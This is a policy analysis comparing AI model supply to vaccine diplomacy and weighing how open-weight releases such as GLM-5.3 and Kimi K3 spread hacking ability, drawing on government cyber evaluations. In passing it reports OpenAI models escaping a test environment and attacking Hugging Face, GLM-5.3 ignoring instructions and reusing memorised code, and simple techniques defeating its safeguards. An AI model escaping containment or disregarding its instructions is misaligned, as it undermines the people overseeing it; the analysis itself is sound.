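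| | Vaccines in 2021 | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Severe in the first half of the year | Only for the most capable models | None for the files, but the chips to run them may be scarce |
| Continuing supply | Second doses and boosters | Needed for every request | Needed only for new versions and fixes |
| Visible source | Obvious at the airport, less so at the clinic | Obvious in a branded app, hidden inside other software | Easy to hide by renaming or adapting the model |
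| Copying | Requires a factory and expertise | The user has nothing to copy | Easy and nearly free |
| Quality gaps | Became clear within months | Change with every release | Grow as the copy ages |
| Replacement | Easy once other vaccines arrived | Easy for routine work, hard for a few uses | Easy for routine work, and the old copy still runs |
| Withdrawal | Possible until delivery | Possible at any time | Impossible |

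#### Threats and cutoffs

China could threaten to withhold vaccines from Ukraine because it hadn't yet delivered the doses and Ukraine couldn't quickly get others. A supplier of a hosted model can threaten to cut off access at any time, but the threat would carry similar weight only in the few demanding uses, such as cyber defence, that have no close substitute. In other uses it would have little force because customers could switch to another model, just as countries could turn to other vaccines by 2023.

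Advanced chips resemble vaccines more closely than models do. They are physical goods in short supply, so a supplier that sends 100,000 to one country has fewer for the next, and it can withhold later shipments. A repeat of the Ukrainian case would probably come from a deal like the one for Qatar's chips.

India's halt to vaccine exports in 2021 is the nearest parallel to the American cutoff of June 2026. India made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence and exported it widely, but stopped most exports that spring to vaccinate its own people during a severe wave of infections. More than a million older people in Nepal had received a first dose and could not get the second on time. India had demanded nothing from Nepal, just as the United States demanded nothing from its allies in 2026. Nepal and Bangladesh turned to China for vaccines, which suggests that an interruption can benefit a rival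 even when it isn't intended as pressure.

#### Rewards for friends

China could give vaccines to Nicaragua after it switched recognition from Taiwan to China, and none to Paraguay, which still recognised Taiwan. It can't be selective in this way with published weights, such as those of Kimi K3, because anyone in Paraguay can download them. China could still favour friendly countries by sharing what it doesn't publish, perhaps through WAICO, or by sending engineers and machines.

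Model weights, like a vaccine recipe, require equipment to use. In early 2022 Afrigen, a South African company, made a small laboratory batch of an mRNA vaccine from the sequence that Moderna had used, without Moderna's help. Scaling that up to millions of doses would have taken years. A ministry that has a model's weights can get the model working in days if it has the chips, but may wait much longer if it doesn't.

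#### Quality and replacement

Competition quickly reduced whatever influence the early vaccines brought. Zhang and Jamali (2022), in *China's "Weaponized" Vaccine*, cite a large Brazilian study in which AstraZeneca's vaccine cut risk by 70 per cent and Sinovac's by 54 per cent. They also note that Thailand and Singapore had signed up with several suppliers from the start. By September 2021 at least six governments, including Chile's and Indonesia's, were recommending or offering a different vaccine as a booster for people who had received a Chinese one. China's exports had almost disappeared by the time Columbia University published its report *Mapping COVID-19 Vaccine Diplomacy*, as buyers turned to more effective vaccines and China concentrated on its own population.

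Russia had similar trouble for a different reason. It promised its Sputnik V vaccine early, then failed to fulfil contracts. *In Mexico, the Window on Russia's Vaccine Diplomacy Is Closing* (Stronski, 2022) reports that Mexico welcomed the vaccine warmly but later became less enthusiastic, and that Russia had so far gained little of the closer economic ties it hoped for.

Users can switch models even more easily than governments switched vaccines, because a programmer can try three models in an afternoon, while a person can't undo a course of vaccine. An early lead in AI may therefore give a supplier even less lasting influence than an early lead in vaccines, except where users have built a lot around one model.

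#### Goodwill towards a supplier of AI

The case that supplying AI would improve a state's reputation rests on analogy with vaccines and other aid. Liu and colleagues told Americans that the same chatbot was either American or Chinese, and measured how the national label affected persuasion. They didn't test whether giving people a useful service changes their opinion of the country that supplied it.

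The vaccine analogy probably overstates the effect of a single model release. Vaccines met an urgent need and often arrived in crates bearing a foreign flag, while a model may save an official an hour and appear under the ministry's own name. But people may use a model every working day for years, and the American HIV programme suggests that sustained help can improve opinion of the country providing it where a short campaign might not. Researchers could test this in Estonia, which has an arrangement with OpenAI, by surveying pupils' opinions of the United States before and after their schools get ChatGPT and comparing them with those of pupils whose schools are still waiting.

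## Effects on proliferation and safety norms

Publishing a capable model to win users abroad also makes it available to criminals and hostile governments. But if a supplier withholds a model, a rival may publish a similar one a few months later. Competition for influence could therefore spread dangerous abilities (proliferation) and make each supplier less willing to be cautious on its own. There is good evidence that hacking ability spreads this way, but much less evidence about biological weapons. Rivalry between states is only part of the cause, since companies mostly publish models for commercial reasons.

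### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that hosts a model can close an attacker's account, tighten its filters or withdraw the model once it notices the attack. Anthropic discovered the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign of 2025 because the hackers were using its service. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If the hackers had run an equally good open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen their activity.

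Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model's weights permanently gives up these options. In American government tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST (2026) cautions that people who host the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well the model scores.

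Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from a model they can run privately, because it could help with many parts of their business at once. On this view a moderately capable model that any gang can run is more dangerous than a better one that only vetted companies can use. That seems right as long as the open model is good enough for the gang's purposes, which testers can measure.

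### The British and American test of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, between its launch and the release of its weights. Their results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench measures whether a model can write code that takes advantage of a known software flaw, called an exploit. It uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and gives credit for each stage a model reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. On none of the 41 tasks did Kimi K3 achieve the most serious outcome, which is the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

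The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

Ten attempts are too few to show exactly how often Kimi K3 would succeed. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 per cent of the time. The average number of steps still makes it fairly safe to say that Kimi K3 was well behind. Its overall cyber rating is also less certain than those of other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

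The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare the models' capabilities, not how much help a member of the public could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger American model whose filters work. GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, is a better comparison for judging how much Moonshot's release added to the danger, and Kimi K3 clearly outperformed it.

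The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route deliberately built in. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in, but they do not claim that it could do the same to a well-run bank.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as an American victory, writing that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" (quoted in a post on the social network Damus, 2026). An official mainly worried about proliferation would have stressed that a model due for public download within days had completed an intrusion. Lutnick was using a safety test to advertise American products, as he had done with CAISI's tests of DeepSeek the year before. The measurements may still be accurate, and a British agency took part in them.

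### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find flaws that no open model can, companies with access to it can fix them before everyone else gets the same ability.

AISI measures the gap by finding an older closed model that does about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on 70 short hacking exercises and a closed model from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a closed model from February, and its general ability to one from December 2025.

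Estimates of how far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is behind the American frontier appear to differ. CAISI put the gap at about four months, according to EconoTimes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the research group Epoch AI's estimate as six to seven months. Different starting dates may account for much of the disagreement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October, which leads to March or April. Counting back four months from GLM-5.3's launch in mid-August also leads to April.

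The latest general estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. These figures cover overall ability. They are a poor guide to how well Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack, because Moonshot deliberately left hacking out of its training.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
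|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, in EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

Having a few months less for repairs can leave many more systems exposed. If organisations repaired half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months (a hypothetical rate), about 40 per cent would still be open to attack after four months, 20 per cent after seven and 10 per cent after ten.

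### Biology

The public evidence on biological weapons is older and thinner. In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to estimate the worst that others might do with the weights. That version fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, then about four months old, and was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. This suggests a gap of at least four months, similar to the one for hacking. But OpenAI ran the test to decide on its own release, and open models have improved a great deal since.

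Developers may be able to publish a useful model that lacks the most dangerous biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on the subject from the training data of a fairly small model. The model then resisted a good deal of further training meant to teach it that knowledge, and was no worse at unrelated tasks. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with a question, so the method makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

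Publishing a model probably helps defenders less in biology than in computing. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best. But a biological attacker also needs a laboratory and practical skill. The case for withholding a model with dangerous biological abilities therefore rests mostly on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

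### How one release undoes another company's restraint

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show with confidence that either model is better. Withholding Mythos Preview had given defenders a lead of between four and five months.

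Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product and benefits if customers think the Chinese model is unsafe. However, tests by other organisations support the main finding. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking among those it had tested. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, gave the model 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

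Irregular also found a reason to discount some test scores. In a separate exercise on finding flaws in public code, GLM-5.3 drew on code memorised in training in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it would presumably do worse on a company's private software. It repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to, which should worry a ministry that wants to let the model work unsupervised.

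GLM-5.3 shows that one developer's restraint can delay the spread of an ability but can't prevent it if a competitor is close behind. Developers can then use one another as an excuse. An American company can argue that there is little point in slowing down when a Chinese company will publish an equivalent within months, and a Chinese company can argue that its release adds little because American models are already better.

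The Chinese company Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This is a real limit, but it rises as competitors improve. If Moonshot counts closed models as part of the frontier, each advance by an American company, perhaps made to stay ahead of China, raises the level of cyber capability that Moonshot considers acceptable to publish.

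Competition with China is a weaker excuse for cutting tests short when Chinese developers are further behind. An American developer with a four-month lead can spend an extra month on testing and still be three months ahead, so it can't use the Chinese threat to justify skipping a week of tests.

### The case for open release

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. These developers and teams often maintain code that everyone else relies on, and few of them would get into a vetted programme.

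Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off a July 2026 intrusion by several OpenAI models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The OpenAI models had escaped their test environment during a test with reduced safeguards. They were closed models, so keeping weights private does not guarantee safety either.

Researchers need weights to study how a model works internally, and some of AISI's safety work depends on them. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an estimated $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed model it matched. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and its closed counterpart, the costs were $0.28 and $12.50. Such savings could determine whether a poor country's cyber agency can check its systems at all, but they are also available to criminals.

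Woodward and Rogoyski make a related case against refusing closed models to allies. If a country's enemies attack with frontier models that its own defenders cannot use, it faces better attackers without getting better defences, like a badly funded organisation running old software. The June 2026 suspension briefly put American allies in that position. An ally's weakness can also harm the supplier, since the two share banks, software and military networks.

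Whether open release helps poorer countries on balance depends on how fast they can fix the security flaws that models find. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. In 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. A government in that position could use a free model for defence, but it would probably need engineers more urgently. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords.

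### Whether the releases have caused attacks

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, no serious attack had been publicly tied to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of known cases is weak evidence, however, because Z.ai has no record of what an attacker does with a private copy, and victims may never learn which tool the attacker used.

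Later that month, people disclosed so many critical software flaws that the period became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. But Lambert's best guess was that more people were working to repair the internet, and that strained emergency teams were a sign of the system working. The disclosures were reports of flaws, which often lead to repairs, so their number doesn't measure attacks. It also doesn't show how much open models contributed, since defenders and attackers had closed models too.

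Some experts doubt that the models add as much as their makers claim. Researchers could already find many of the same flaws by other means, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security company Aisle said its own system beat Mythos in several tests. If ordinary tools are nearly as good, releasing a model adds less danger but also helps defenders less.

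### The American debate over Chinese open weights

In June 2026 Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the chips and data for a competitive frontier model. By late July, the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 were about to be released, and the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models. Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open weights. None of them sells access to a closed frontier model (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Buytaert counts more than 230 signatories, perhaps because others added their names to the same letter later.

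The signatories included chipmakers, server companies and cloud operators, which earn money when customers run their own models. Companies that sell closed models would gain if a ban removed their cheapest competitors. Each side's safety arguments closely matched its commercial interests, so the arguments are best judged by their content.

A ban based on a model's country of origin would do little to limit proliferation, because criminals would ignore it and an American open-weight model with the same hacking ability would remain legal. Commercial and political competition with China therefore explains such a ban better than the danger of misuse. Mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, which Amodei supported, fit a safety aim better. A narrower ban on Chinese models in government systems could also be a sincere security measure, because officials may fear hidden faults unrelated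 to criminal misuse.

A ban would be difficult to enforce too. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A ban could also affect other governments. If American cloud companies had to stop serving Chinese models, a foreign ministry that rents servers from one of them could lose its backup model.

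### Testing before release

President Trump's June 2026 order set up formally voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers have also accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Safety explains the testing itself better than state influence does. The limit on GPT-5.6 delayed access for most American companies as well as foreign ones, and no foreign government could have ended it by making a concession. Customer approval is more open to political use, because officials can easily move from asking what customers will do with a model to asking which country they come from.

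Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 in a broadly similar way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners had access in the meantime. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. Concordia was not a neutral judge, because it had written a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai.

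Z.ai probably delayed the release partly for publicity. It presented the launch as a challenge to Mythos, and announcing that a model is too powerful to publish immediately is good advertising. Two weeks is also very little time to repair other people's software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. The delay set a useful precedent but did little to slow proliferation.

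Moonshot's decision on Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence of caution, because the company gave up something customers might have wanted. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises but kept the model's general programming skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot announced this on 24 October, eight days after the Chinese government proposed export controls on hacking technology. Moonshot must have made the choice before the draft controls appeared, because a company can't retrain a model of that size in eight days. It may still have known what officials were thinking and wanted to please them.

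Anyone can test a published model without the supplier's permission. Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found it more than twice as good at developing attack code as the previous version, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan doesn't compete to supply frontier models, so its motive for the test was more likely safety than influence. Such tests usually come after the weights are public, so they can guide defenders but can't prevent the release.

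### Security clauses in Chinese policy

A voluntary framework that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025 lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 also includes controls on hacking technology for safety reasons, since China's power grid and banks are as exposed to hacking as those of any other country.

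The draft's lenient treatment of open releases fits that aim poorly. The draft would not affect GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public, and granting a new release an automatic licence does not test whether the model is dangerous. Commercial interest and the wish to keep foreign users explain the leniency better than safety does.

### The Trump and Xi talks

Trump and Xi lead the only two governments that could limit the release of most frontier models, so their talks on AI in autumn 2026 also mattered to other countries. Such talks may produce agreements that require little of either side. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise may be valuable in a crisis, but it did not require either country to withhold a model or change how its companies did business.

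An agreement on dangerous releases would require more of both governments, which would have to choose common tests for hacking and biological abilities and stop their companies from publishing the weights of models that score above an agreed level. Each government could easily check whether the other complied, because anyone can see published weights. Secret military use would be much harder to check, so an agreement limited to publication has a better chance of working than one that also covers military use.

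A limit on open releases would mainly restrict China, whose leading companies publish their models while American ones mostly host theirs. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as more chips or reliable access to hosted American models, but Washington has spent years restricting both. Shared danger better explains why the two governments would talk, since criminals with a downloaded model threaten both countries. But the limit would also take away China's main way of reaching foreign users, and Beijing would have reason to suspect that this was Washington's aim.
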